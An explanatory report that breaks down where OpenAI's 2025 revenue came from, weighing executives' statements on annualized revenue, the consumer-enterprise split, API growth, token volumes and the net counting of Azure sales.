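# Where OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from

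## What OpenAI sells and how its revenue is counted

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. It earns its money mainly by selling access to its AI models. Individuals pay for fuller versions of ChatGPT, employers buy ChatGPT for their staff, and software developers pay to run the models in their own products. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so its full financial results are not public, and outsiders work out its revenue from executives' remarks, leaks and estimates.

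In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, put the company's annualized revenue for 2025 (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at more than $20 billion. She listed what OpenAI sells but didn't give the revenue from each item. The percentages reported elsewhere are hard to compare. Later in 2026 Friar described revenue as "about 50-50" between enterprises and consumers, according to The AI Corner's *OpenAI's $122B masterclass*, while other reports attribute well over half to ChatGPT or to its individual subscribers. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different months and the same sales are grouped in different ways.

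### The three product lines in 2025

In July 2025, the main subscriptions for individuals were Plus and Pro, which ARY News' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* lists at $20 and $200 a month. A cheaper plan, Go, appeared in India in August 2025, according to a guide to the plans by the software company tl;dv. Go had spread to 171 countries by the time OpenAI brought it to the United States in January 2026 at $8 a month, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*. All three plans charge a flat monthly fee, regardless of how much a subscriber uses ChatGPT. Most users pay nothing, and OpenAI began earning money from them through advertising only in 2026.

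Organisations buy business seats, each of which gives one user a paid place in a shared ChatGPT workspace. The plan for smaller organisations, Team, launched at $30 per user a month, or $25 with annual billing, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Team subscription*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pricing* still listed the annual rate as $25 in early 2026. OpenAI renamed the plan Business on 29 August 2025 and changed nothing else about it at the time, according to its *ChatGPT Business overview*. That help page now lists a standard seat at $25 a month, or $20 with annual billing, so multiplying a 2025 seat count by these lower prices would understate revenue.

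Larger organisations buy Enterprise, which has no list price. OpenAI invoices them and gives volume discounts, so outsiders cannot work out what a big customer pays by counting its staff. Quartz also counts Edu, the plan for universities, among the business products.

A seat is mostly a fixed charge. By August 2025, though, OpenAI was already letting Team and Enterprise customers buy credits for extra use, and some Enterprise agreements now charge by the token, the unit of text, often part of a word, that OpenAI uses to meter its models. The split between fixed and metered charges is therefore a poor proxy for the split between seat and API revenue, and it is getting worse over time.

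The API lets developers and companies run OpenAI's models inside their own software, and they pay by use. GPT-5, the main model OpenAI released in August 2025, cost $1.25 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. A shop whose customer-service program read 100 million tokens in a month and wrote 10 million would have owed $225. If it then switched the program off, it would have owed nothing the next month. A ChatGPT Business subscription includes no API use, so a company that uses both pays for them separately.

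### Annualized, recurring and recognized revenue

A hypothetical company sells $1 million of software in January and increases its sales by equal steps each month until it sells $2 million in December. Its sales for the year total $18 million, which it books in its accounts as recognized revenue. Its annualized revenue in December, also called its run rate, is $24 million, which is December's sales times 12. The company has never sold $24 million in a year, but it will next year if monthly sales stay at December's level.

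OpenAI recognizes revenue as it delivers a service rather than when the customer pays. If a customer pays $1,200 on 1 December for a year's subscription, OpenAI records $100 of revenue in December and the other $1,100 over the next eleven months.

Annual recurring revenue (ARR), strictly defined, is narrower than a run rate because it covers only sales that customers have signed up to repeat. If $1.6 million of the December sales came from subscriptions and $400,000 from customers who pay by use and can stop at any time, strict ARR would be $19.2 million. OpenAI uses ARR to mean much the same thing as annualized revenue. The $10 billion of ARR it announced in June 2025 included API sales, according to the CNBC report quoted in *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth*, by the software developer Simon Willison.

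Because OpenAI was growing so fast, its run rate at the end of 2025 was much higher than its revenue for the year. The run rate was about $5.5 billion in December 2024 and $10 billion in June 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says its annualized revenue hits $10 billion* (2025). By late July it had reached $12 billion, or $1 billion a month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hits $12 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2025). The Information, a technology news site, later reported that it was $21.4 billion at the end of the year. If the run rate rose in a straight line between each of those dates, revenue for 2025 would be about $12.4 billion, a crude estimate but close to the $13.07 billion of recognized revenue in OpenAI's leaked audited accounts. The $20 billion and $13 billion figures are therefore compatible, but reading a headline about $20 billion "in 2025"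 as the year's sales would overstate them by about half.

Revenue from a single month can also be unrepresentative. Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of AI companies' finances, suspects that subscription revenue dips in the summer, when school is out, though he admits in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, that he cannot prove it.

### OpenAI's own method

In June 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company calculated its $10 billion annualized revenue figure by multiplying current monthly revenue by 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hits $10 Billion in annual revenue*.

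By March 2026 the wording had changed slightly. Sri Muppidi, a reporter at The Information, wrote that OpenAI multiplies the last four weeks' revenue by 12, and the same formula appears in GMT8 Press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026). Taken literally, this formula covers only 48 of the 52 weeks in a year. Multiplying by 13 instead would raise the $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to about $23.2 billion. Perhaps "four weeks" loosely means "a month", since an earlier article in The Information, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* by Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, gives the formula as the past month's revenue times 12. The uncertainty is about 8% of the total. It doesn't affect percentages if OpenAI scales every product up in the same way, but it does affect any dollar amounts calculated from them.

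The run rate also depends on the length of the period used to calculate it. OpenAI's run rate in February 2026 was $25 billion, but GMT8 Press adds that using only the latest week, a peak, would have given around $30 billion. The four missing weeks may again explain part of that gap, since $25 billion over a 48-week year is equivalent to $27.1 billion over 52 weeks. The rest would come from using a very good week.

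In December 2026, a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's slowing sales gave a rather different description. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI combines the money from active subscriptions in a period such as a month or a quarter with a yearly projection of how much customers will use its products. *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) also describes active subscriptions plus a projection of recent use. Landymore's wording is almost certainly inexact, because it would add one month of subscriptions to twelve months of usage. Presumably OpenAI scales both up to a year.

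Even so, the December method can give a different answer from the March one. Suppose a service charges $20 a month and grows steadily from 100,000 to 110,000 subscribers over a month. It takes in about $2.1 million that month, which annualizes to $25.2 million. The subscriptions active on the last day are worth $26.4 million a year. Projecting usage also allows for judgement, unlike multiplying a month's revenue by 12.

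OpenAI may have changed its method during 2026, or the reporters may have described one method in two ways. The company declined to explain its calculation to Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). For 2025 figures, the spokesperson's formula, one month's revenue times 12, is the safest assumption because it dates from that year and came from the company.

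### Sales outside the total

The $10 billion figure from June 2025 excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft, a major backer of OpenAI, and large one-time deals, an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC. The Reuters text in Daily Sabah lists the same two exclusions. The Decoder writes "custom contracts" instead of one-time deals, which would leave out far more revenue because OpenAI negotiates its larger Enterprise agreements individually. The CNBC and Reuters wording is the better guide.

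Friar attached no such note to the $20 billion, so it is unclear whether the same exclusions apply to it. Recognized revenue includes licensing and one-time deals. If OpenAI leaves those out of its run rate, the total will be lower and a product will have a somewhat larger share of annualized revenue than of recognized revenue, even when the business hasn't changed.

OpenAI and its rival Anthropic count some sales through partners differently. Customers can buy AI services directly from the model's developer or from cloud companies, which rent out computing power. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Anthropic's service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply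 with American accounting rules.

In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI had reached $70 billion in annualized revenue. OpenAI's usual method gave $50 billion. The larger figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's method, so that investors could compare the two companies. Nobody has published the same comparison for 2025, but where OpenAI booked only its share of a sale that year, its revenue also understates what customers spent on its models. This probably affects API revenue most, since customers who buy a model from a cloud company usually want to run it inside other software.

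### Product against customer

People who divide OpenAI's revenue in two do it either by product, into ChatGPT and the API, or by customer, into consumers and enterprises. Consumer subscriptions and the API fall on opposite sides in both splits, but business seats count as ChatGPT revenue in the first and enterprise revenue in the second. The amounts below are invented, for a company with $100 of revenue.

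| Line | Revenue | Side in the product cut | Side in the customer cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $55 | ChatGPT | Consumer |
| Business seats | $20 | ChatGPT | Enterprise |
| API | $25 | API | Enterprise |

This company gets 75% of its revenue from ChatGPT and 55% from consumers. The 75% includes business seats, so a journalist who attributes it all to consumers is counting those seats as consumer revenue. Friar's "about 50-50" is a split between enterprise and consumer customers, so a percentage for ChatGPT as a whole neither supports nor refutes it.

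The overlap also makes it possible to recover the missing line. Write *C* for the share of consumer subscriptions, *B* for business seats and *A* for the API, and leave any other income aside, so that *C* + *B* + *A* = 100%. The product cut gives *A* on its own, and the customer cut gives *B* + *A* as the enterprise share. Subtract one from the other and the seats remain:

*B* = enterprise share − API share

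In the example that is 45% − 25% = 20%. Either cut alone leaves one pair of lines stuck together.

The subtraction works only if both shares describe the same period and the same total, and it is sensitive to rounding. If executives rounded both figures to the nearest five percentage points, the true enterprise share could be anywhere from 42.5% to 47.5% and the API share anywhere from 22.5% to 27.5%, so business seats could be anywhere from 15% to 25% of revenue. OpenAI appears to use "enterprise" for business seats and the API together, but it is unclear whether that includes an individual programmer with a $30 API bill. A lawyer who pays for Plus herself and uses it for work presumably counts as a consumer.

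## Sarah Friar's figures for total revenue and the enterprise share

OpenAI's official figures for 2025 come mostly from Friar. In her post of 18 January 2026, she reported the company's ARR alongside its computing capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. The last column of the table shows her revenue figures divided by her capacity figures.

| Year | ARR | Computing capacity | ARR per gigawatt |
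|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 GW | $10 billion |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 GW | $10 billion |
| 2025 | More than $20 billion | About 1.9 GW | At least $10.5 billion |

Friar didn't give a month for any of these figures, but the last can only be a run rate from late in the year.

Friar listed consumer subscriptions, workplace subscriptions, usage charges on top of the workplace plans, and the API as sources of revenue, but gave no amounts for them. Commerce and advertising are more recent additions, and she mentioned licensing and fees tied to results only as ideas for the future. She also said that daily and weekly user numbers were at record highs, but these don't show how much each source brought in, since most users pay nothing.

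Her "$20B+" is a minimum. Two people with knowledge of the figures told The Information that the year-end run rate was $21.4 billion, or about $1.8 billion a month. A much later figure supports this. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so revenue in the third quarter of 2025 must have been a little over $3.3 billion. If monthly revenue rose steadily from $1 billion in July 2025 to $1.8 billion in December, the total for that quarter would be about $3.5 billion, which is close.

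Friar's figures for earlier years are rougher. Her ARR of $6 billion for 2024 means $1.5 billion a quarter, but in a post of 31 March OpenAI (2026) put its revenue at the end of 2024 at $1 billion a quarter. Daily Sabah gives a run rate between the two, $5.5 billion for December 2024, so probably Friar rounded up and OpenAI rounded down. Her $2 billion for 2023 also looks high, since The Information's earlier article about annualized revenue doubling to $3.4 billion "since late 2023" implies a starting point of about $1.7 billion.

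### Revenue and computing capacity

Friar wrote that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute", and that with more computing power in those years the company would have won customers and made money from them faster. By her figures, OpenAI had about $10 billion of ARR per gigawatt in each of those years.

Some of that regularity comes from rounding. With $1.7 billion, $5.5 billion and $21.4 billion in place of her revenue figures, ARR per gigawatt rises from $8.5 billion to $9.2 billion and then to $11.3 billion, an increase of about a third in two years. The capacity figures are rounded too. "0.2 GW" could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, which alone would put the 2023 ratio between $8 billion and $13 billion. Even allowing for rounding, ARR and capacity both roughly tripled each year.

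Three data points can't show whether computing power drives revenue or revenue drives computing power. Perhaps OpenAI had more willing customers than it could serve, and sold more whenever it added capacity. Or fast-growing sales may have persuaded investors to pay for more data centres. Better models could also have both raised demand and made new capacity easier to finance. Any of these would give a steady ratio, as would two unrelated quantities that happened to triple every year. Friar described a loop in which computing power leads to better products and revenue "funds the next wave of compute". She also conceded that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage and sometimes falls behind it.

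Events in late 2026 suggest that capacity isn't the only limit on revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue stopped growing in the autumn, and insiders blamed a poorly received model and customers who hadn't increased their spending, according to Landymore. Testing this properly would also require data on OpenAI's capacity in those months.

Even if the relationship is real, it can't be used to divide revenue between products. Some of the computing power goes to research and free ChatGPT users, and Friar didn't split the rest between subscriptions and the API.

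### The consumer-enterprise split

According to Gulf News, Friar told Bloomberg TV in October 2024 that consumer subscriptions made up roughly 75% of OpenAI's business, and she described its enterprise businesses as "young". Enterprise revenue was therefore at most about a quarter of the total.

She gave the most useful figure for 2025 in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Becky Quick of CNBC had pointed out that Anthropic was "80/20 enterprise versus consumer", and Friar replied with OpenAI's own numbers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes the exchange:

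- "At the end of last year, sitting right here", she would have called the business 70/30, with consumers first.
- "Today that number is 60/40."
- She expected to end 2026 "closer to 50/50".

Her first remark is ambiguous. "The end of last year" would normally mean December 2025, but "sitting right here" suggests she meant the previous Davos meeting, in January 2025. The earlier date fits the revenue figures better. At December 2025's annual run rate of $21.4 billion, a 70/30 split would have meant about $15 billion from consumers and $6.4 billion from enterprises. For the split to reach 60/40 a few weeks later without a fall in consumer revenue, enterprise revenue would have had to rise to $10 billion and the total to $25 billion, which OpenAI didn't reach until the end of February. The 70/30 split therefore probably describes the start of 2025, although press reports in October 2025 also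 put the consumer share at 70%, so much of the shift may have come late in the year.

In a post on 31 March, OpenAI wrote that enterprise made up "more than 40%" of revenue and was on track to match consumer by the end of 2026. Dresser (2026), then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, repeated both claims in almost identical words on 8 April in *The next phase of enterprise AI*. A week later Friar told the Associated Press that business customers accounted for 40% of revenue, up from about 20% when she joined the company in 2024, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI focuses on business users amid competition with rival Anthropic*.

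By August, enterprise revenue had moved ahead. "We entered the year at 60-40," Friar told a shareholder meeting on 14 August, and she said enterprise had grown faster than the company expected, according to an attendee quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. The 60-40 split is the best evidence for the mix at the end of 2025 because she tied it to the start of the year. The quotation doesn't specify which side had the 60, but her remarks at Davos do.

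In November, Friar described OpenAI's revenue as half enterprise and half consumer, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

| Period described | Enterprise share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, when Friar joined | About 20% | O'Brien |
| October 2024 | At most about 25% | Gulf News |
| Probably the start of 2025 | 30% | Parekh |
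| Start of 2026 | 40% | Parekh, The Next Web |
| March and April 2026 | 40% or slightly more | OpenAI, Dresser, O'Brien |
| August 2026 | More than 50% | The Next Web |
| November 2026 | About 50% | 杨 |

None of these shares comes from audited accounts. Friar also had a reason to emphasise enterprise, since OpenAI was competing for investors with a company that earned most of its money from business customers. Still, the figures form a plausible sequence, and she gave the 60/40 split both on television and to OpenAI's shareholders.

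At the end of 2025, businesses accounted for 40 percent of OpenAI's revenue and consumers for about 60 percent, so a headline saying that most of its revenue came from businesses would be wrong. The phrase "on track to reach parity" also means that enterprise revenue had not yet caught up with consumer revenue.

The Next Web made a different error in its August headline, which said that enterprise revenue had overtaken ChatGPT revenue. Enterprise revenue had overtaken only consumer revenue, and ChatGPT revenue also includes business seats.

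### What "enterprise" includes

OpenAI hasn't published a definition of enterprise revenue. The 40% figure is much more useful if it includes the API, because the remaining 60% is then close to the share of revenue from consumer subscriptions.

Friar's enterprise share probably includes API revenue. Her consumer and enterprise percentages add up to 100, so API revenue has to belong to one of the two categories, and it would be strange to count a software company's API bill as consumer revenue. She was also answering a question about Anthropic's 80/20 split. Anthropic sells its models to businesses through its API, so her reply would have been a poor comparison if she had left out OpenAI's API revenue.

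The spring posts also suggest that OpenAI counts API sales as enterprise revenue. OpenAI described its consumer business in one paragraph, which covers ChatGPT's users, subscribers and advertising, and its enterprise business in another. The enterprise paragraph gives the 40% share, the number of tokens that OpenAI's APIs process (more than 15 billion a minute) and the number of people using Codex, its coding agent. Dresser used the same API figure as evidence of enterprise growth. She also named Cursor as an existing customer, and Cursor is an API customer, since its code editor runs on AI models from several developers.

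In an article that Parekh quotes, The Information treats the category the same way, judging OpenAI's enterprise business "likely bigger than Anthropic's" because many companies pay for ChatGPT as well as the API.

Some evidence points the other way. Elsewhere in its March post, OpenAI listed "ChatGPT, the API, and our enterprise products" separately, and it distinguished "enterprise deployment" from "developer usage". EMARKETER's *Davos turns into the enterprise AI sales showcase* attributes the 40% to "ChatGPT's enterprise customers", which would leave out the API, but that is the outlet's paraphrase. In the transcript, Friar talks about "our business" and doesn't limit the share to ChatGPT, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Compete for Enterprise Clients* refers simply to enterprise customers. The lists in the March post describe products and activities, whereas the 40% is a share of revenue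 in a two-way split.

So "enterprise" very probably means business seats plus the API. The main uncertainty is still how OpenAI counts individual developers, but their accounts are unlikely to change the total much.

Consumer revenue also had fewer sources in 2025 than it did later. The 60% consumer share at the start of 2026 should consist almost entirely of subscriptions, apart from commerce, which Friar mentioned in January without giving an amount. It can't include advertising, because OpenAI didn't begin testing ads until February. By August 2026, advertising was approaching $1 billion a year, according to The Next Web.

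Sixty percent of a $21.4 billion run rate is about $12.8 billion a year from consumers, which leaves $8.6 billion for business seats and the API together. If Friar rounded to the nearest five percentage points, the consumer figure could be from $12.3 billion to $13.4 billion. Her statements don't show how the $8.6 billion divides between seats and the API. A January 2026 statement about API growth by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is more direct evidence on that split.

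### Run rate or full year

Friar's statements describe the rate of sales at a particular time. She said "Today that number is 60/40" and "We entered the year at 60-40", and the March post gives the share that enterprise "now" makes up. None of these statements gives a share for the whole of 2025. It's unclear whether she used one month's sales or a slightly longer period, but the shares apply to the run rate of $21.4 billion, not to the $13 billion of recognized revenue.

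If the enterprise share rose during 2025, the full-year share must have been below 40%, by an amount that depends on when the rise happened. If the share climbed evenly from 30% to 40% over the year, and monthly revenue followed the run rates reported for December 2024, June, July and December 2025, the full-year average is between 36% and 37%. The later months count for more because sales were higher. If the share instead stayed at 30% until October and then rose quickly, the average is about 32%. Applied to the year's recognized revenue, these two assumptions give enterprise revenue of $4.2 billion to $4.8 billion, compared with about $5.2 billion at a 40% share.

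The same shares imply that enterprise revenue grew much faster than consumer revenue. At the start of 2025, the run rate was $5.5 billion, with 70% from consumers and 30% from enterprises, or about $3.9 billion and $1.7 billion a year. By the end of the year, enterprise revenue had grown roughly fivefold and consumer revenue had a little more than tripled. Consumers still added more revenue, about $9 billion a year compared with $7 billion from enterprises, because they started from a much higher base.

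The November split may describe a quarter instead of a moment. Friar said that enterprise business had doubled from the previous quarter and that consumer sales had grown 20%, according to 杨, while total revenue grew by nearly 50%. Take $100 of revenue in the second quarter, of which enterprises paid *E*:

2*E* + 1.2(100 − *E*) = 150

This gives *E* = 37.5. In the third quarter enterprises would have paid $75 out of $150, or half. The second-quarter share of 37.5% is a little below the "more than 40%" of March, but the growth rates are round numbers, and enterprise growth of 90% would raise the share to 43%. The match is only suggestive, because Forlini reports OpenAI as saying that its enterprise *run rate* doubled in the quarter, which is a different measure.

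### Later totals

OpenAI's annualized revenue changed so much in 2026 that a percentage from one season can't safely be applied to another. It was $25 billion at the end of February. Friar, quoted in the CEOInterviews.AI profile *Sarah Friar*, said it grew 77% between the end of June and the end of September, to $50 billion, which implies about $28 billion in June. At the August shareholder meeting, the figure was $40 billion. The Next Web calls this "roughly double a year ago", but the run rate in late July 2025 was only $12 billion. The $40 billion was roughly double the figure from the start of 2026.

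Growth then stopped. The run rate at the end of November was still about $50 billion, around 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations, according to Forlini.

The revenue mix could shift noticeably within a month. In July 2026 total revenue rose 20% and business customers were "up 32%", according to The Next Web. If the 32% refers to revenue, an enterprise share of 45% in June would have become 49.5% in July. Friar had expected consumer and enterprise revenue to be equal at the end of the year, but enterprise was ahead by mid-August. Applying her even split from November 2026 to the December 2025 run rate would shift about $2.1 billion a year from consumer to enterprise revenue.

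## Sam Altman's statement on API growth

On 22 January 2026, four days after Friar's post, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had added more than $1 billion of ARR in the past month "just from our API business". He added that people think of OpenAI mostly as ChatGPT, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI is making more than $1 billion a month from something*. Friar's percentages combine the API with business seats, so a figure for the API alone is useful, although Altman gave only the increase in ARR and not the total.

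### What the $1 billion measures

ARR is a yearly rate, so an extra $1 billion of it means about $83 million more revenue a month. Altman's statement fits different starting levels of API revenue equally well. For example, if the API brought in $400 million in the month to late December, it brought in about $483 million in the month to late January, and its ARR rose from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion. If it started at $200 million, its ARR rose from $2.4 billion to $3.4 billion.

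OpenAI may measure revenue in four-week periods instead of calendar months, which would make the increase about $77 million per period. According to The Information's own article, the run rate is four weeks' revenue multiplied by 13. The multiplier of 12 given earlier, which GMT8 Press also printed, is wrong. The $21.4 billion run rate for the end of 2025 therefore already covers 52 weeks and needs no upward adjustment.

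Business Insider's headline wrongly presented the yearly rate as monthly income, with OpenAI "making more than $1 billion a month" from the API. That would be $12 billion a year, more than half of OpenAI's run rate at the time and well above the $8.6 billion that business seats and the API earned together. The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month* correctly reports that the increase equals about 5% of OpenAI's total ARR and that the API's share of revenue remains unclear. Readers could still mistake the 5% for that share.

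API customers pay for what they use, so a burst of usage by a few large customers could have raised ARR by hundreds of millions of dollars, even if none of them had committed to keep spending.

### The API's part in OpenAI's growth

OpenAI's run rate rose from $21.4 billion at the end of December to $25 billion at the end of February, an average of about $1.8 billion a month. If the month Altman described was typical of that period, the API accounted for at least 55% of the growth.

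The month Altman cited may not have been typical, since he chose which month to publicise and executives seldom publicise average ones. Friar's percentages imply that seats and the API together added a little under $600 million of annualized revenue a month over 2025. The API alone added far more than that in Altman's month. Some of the difference arose because OpenAI's total grew faster in the second half of the year than in the first.

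Enterprise's share of revenue offers a rough check on Altman's statement. If the API added $1 billion in each of January and February while seat revenue stayed flat, enterprise revenue would have risen from $8.6 billion a year to $10.6 billion, or 42% of the $25 billion total. That fits the "more than 40%" in OpenAI's post of 31 March. But if the share was barely above 40%, enterprise revenue grew by only about $700 million a month, and the API can't have grown as fast as Altman said in both months.

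Also, only about ten days of the period he described, 22 December to 22 January, were in 2025. If API sales rose evenly, the run rate had risen by roughly $300 million by 31 December. The increase added less than $5 million to recognized revenue for 2025 because the higher rate had applied for only a few days.

### The API's reported size

The last clear figure for the API's total revenue is from March 2024, when it reached an annualized $1 billion, triple the level of mid-2023, according to The Information. That was 29% of the $3.4 billion total reported for OpenAI a few months later, and probably a larger share of the company's total in March, when OpenAI was smaller.

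This fits badly with Friar's figure of about 20% for business customers when she joined in 2024. OpenAI's run rate ended that year at about $5.5 billion, and 20% of that is only $1.1 billion, which would leave almost nothing for business seats even if the API hadn't grown since March. At the midyear run rate of $3.4 billion, 20% is less than the API alone was earning. Her early percentages may have left out small developers who pay by card, or she may have been speaking imprecisely. The evidence from 2026 still favours counting the API as enterprise revenue, but this mismatch leaves some doubt. If the 40% excludes part of the API, consumer subscriptions made up less than 60% of revenue at the end of 2025.

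Later announcements, including the one of $10 billion in ARR in June 2025, gave no API total. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a November 2026 Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, described strong API sales in the third quarter but also gave no amount. An official figure may not appear until OpenAI publishes its prospectus, the document a company issues before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, Forlini (2026) expects the prospectus sometime in 2027. Until then, the closest substitutes are forecasts in documents that OpenAI showed to investors.

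Altman's statement allows some loose limits. API revenue was at least $2 billion a year after the increase, unless it had at some point fallen below its March 2024 level. If "enterprise" includes the whole API, API revenue must also have been some way below enterprise revenue, which was about $9 billion a year by late January, since business seats brought in money too.

If the API reached at most $9 billion after adding $1 billion, it started from at most $8 billion and grew by at least 12% in the month. OpenAI as a whole was growing by about 8% a month, so the API's share of revenue was almost certainly rising around the turn of the year. That share was therefore probably lower for 2025 as a whole than for December.

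### Token volumes

OpenAI has disclosed more about how much text its API handles. At DevDay, its October 2025 developer conference, OpenAI (2025) put the volume at 6 billion tokens a minute. Altman gave the 2023 figure as 200 million, according to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). By the end of March 2026, the volume was more than 15 billion tokens a minute.

| Date | API tokens per minute | Multiple of 2023 |
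|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 200 million | 1 |
| October 2025 | 6 billion | 30 |
| March 2026 | More than 15 billion | More than 75 |

Revenue can't have grown at the same pace. API revenue in mid-2023 was about $330 million a year, a third of the March 2024 level. A 75-fold increase would have brought it to $25 billion, the annualized revenue of the entire company in February 2026. So the average token must have become much cheaper.

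How much cheaper depends on what customers were buying. OpenAI charges far more for its largest models than for its small ones, and more for output than for input. It also gives a large discount on cached input, which is text the system has recently processed, such as long instructions that a program sends with every request. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, cost $2.50 per million tokens of new input, $0.25 for cached input and $15 for output.

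Most tokens seem to be input. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies, customers sent 49.9 billion tokens to GPT-5.4 in a day and received 480 million, or about 100 input tokens for every output token, according to OpenRouter's *GPT-5.4*. This is one model on one marketplace, so OpenAI's direct customers may behave differently.

Suppose, though, that all 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 7.9 quadrillion a year, went through GPT-5.4 in that proportion. Customers would owe about $21 billion a year with no caching and about $3 billion if all the input were cached. Caching alone changes the estimate nearly sevenfold, and cheaper models or the discounts that large customers negotiate would lower it further. It's also unclear whether OpenAI's count includes traffic from its own products, such as Codex.

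The token figures support Altman on one point, that API use was growing quickly in the period that includes the month he described. Volume rose two and a half times between October and March, or about 17% a month. If API revenue had grown at the same rate, an increase of $1 billion in one month would imply a starting level of about $6 billion, but the price per token could easily have risen or fallen as customers switched models.

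### Who and what drove the growth

In the remarks Business Insider quoted, Altman credited only "the API team" and named no customer or model. The article mentions Perplexity, an AI search company, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, as examples of businesses that use OpenAI's models. It doesn't give their spending, and they may not have contributed to the January increase.

TBPN Digest's *OpenAI adds $1B in API ARR in a single month* (2026) credits the growth to enterprise deals, including a major contract with ServiceNow, a business software company. The digest says the emphasis on enterprise sales comes from OpenAI, but nothing in the quoted post supports this. A large contract could well have contributed, but without its value or start date, it explains little about that month's growth.

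OpenAI's own explanations came later and concern later months. In its March post, OpenAI credited GPT-5.4 with record use in "agentic workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own, but that model didn't exist in January. OpenAI also said Codex had more than 2 million weekly users, five times as many as three months earlier. That implies about 400,000 at the end of December, so most of the growth in users probably came after the month Altman described.

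Codex revenue also spans more than one product. The Information credited Codex in a headline with boosting OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Asplund (2026), in *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, an article for the research firm Sacra, put its annualized revenue at $1 billion in January. The match with Altman's $1 billion is a coincidence, because his figure is an increase in revenue and Asplund's is the total for Codex. Codex also comes bundled with ChatGPT, as Asplund points out, so adding all its revenue to the API would double-count the part that belongs to subscriptions and seats.

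Amazon's cloud business is an even less likely explanation. Dresser called demand through OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon "frankly staggering", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026), but she was writing in the spring. By the third quarter, demand for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's image models was driving API sales, according to 孙. None of these explanations applies to 2025.

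### Sales through Microsoft's Azure

A company that wants to build software on OpenAI's models can buy access from OpenAI or from Microsoft, which resells the models through its cloud service, Azure. OpenAI receives 20% of what Azure customers pay for its models and records only that 20% as revenue, according to reporting by The Information that Parekh quotes.

This is net counting, whereas Anthropic counts such sales gross, at the full price the customer pays. The accounting professor Francine McKenna explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the choice depends on which company is the "principal" in the sale, roughly the one that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal because Microsoft runs the Azure service.

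OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue, which causes confusion with the other 20% share. OpenAI counts that revenue before making the payment. The table shows how $100 of customer spending moves through each route.

| | Bought from OpenAI | Bought through Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| OpenAI records as revenue | $100 | $20 |
| OpenAI then pays Microsoft | $20 | Nothing |

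If a customer moved its spending from Azure to OpenAI, OpenAI's API revenue from that customer would rise fivefold even if the customer used the same number of tokens. Some API growth could come from such moves, but there is no evidence of how common they were in the month Altman described.

In June 2024, OpenAI's cut of Azure sales made up just 5% of its annualized revenue, according to The Information. That was $170 million out of $3.4 billion, which implies Azure sales of about $850 million. This is close to the $1 billion that The Information reported for the Azure service around then.

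By early 2026 these amounts were much larger. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who said that counting gross would have added up to $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate. Asplund estimates that it would have raised the run rate from $25 billion to about $35 billion. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) attributes roughly $11 billion of Microsoft's annualized AI revenue to the Azure service. Applying the 20% rate to each of these figures gives the same three quantities.

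| Estimate for early 2026 | Customers' spending through resale | OpenAI's recorded share | Added by gross counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti | Up to $10 billion | Up to $2 billion | Up to $8 billion |
| Asplund | $12.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Dubach | $11 billion | $2.2 billion | $8.8 billion |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't fully independent because Dubach uses some of Sacra's data. Albergotti's figure covers cloud partners in general, although Azure must have made up nearly all of it so soon after the Amazon deal.

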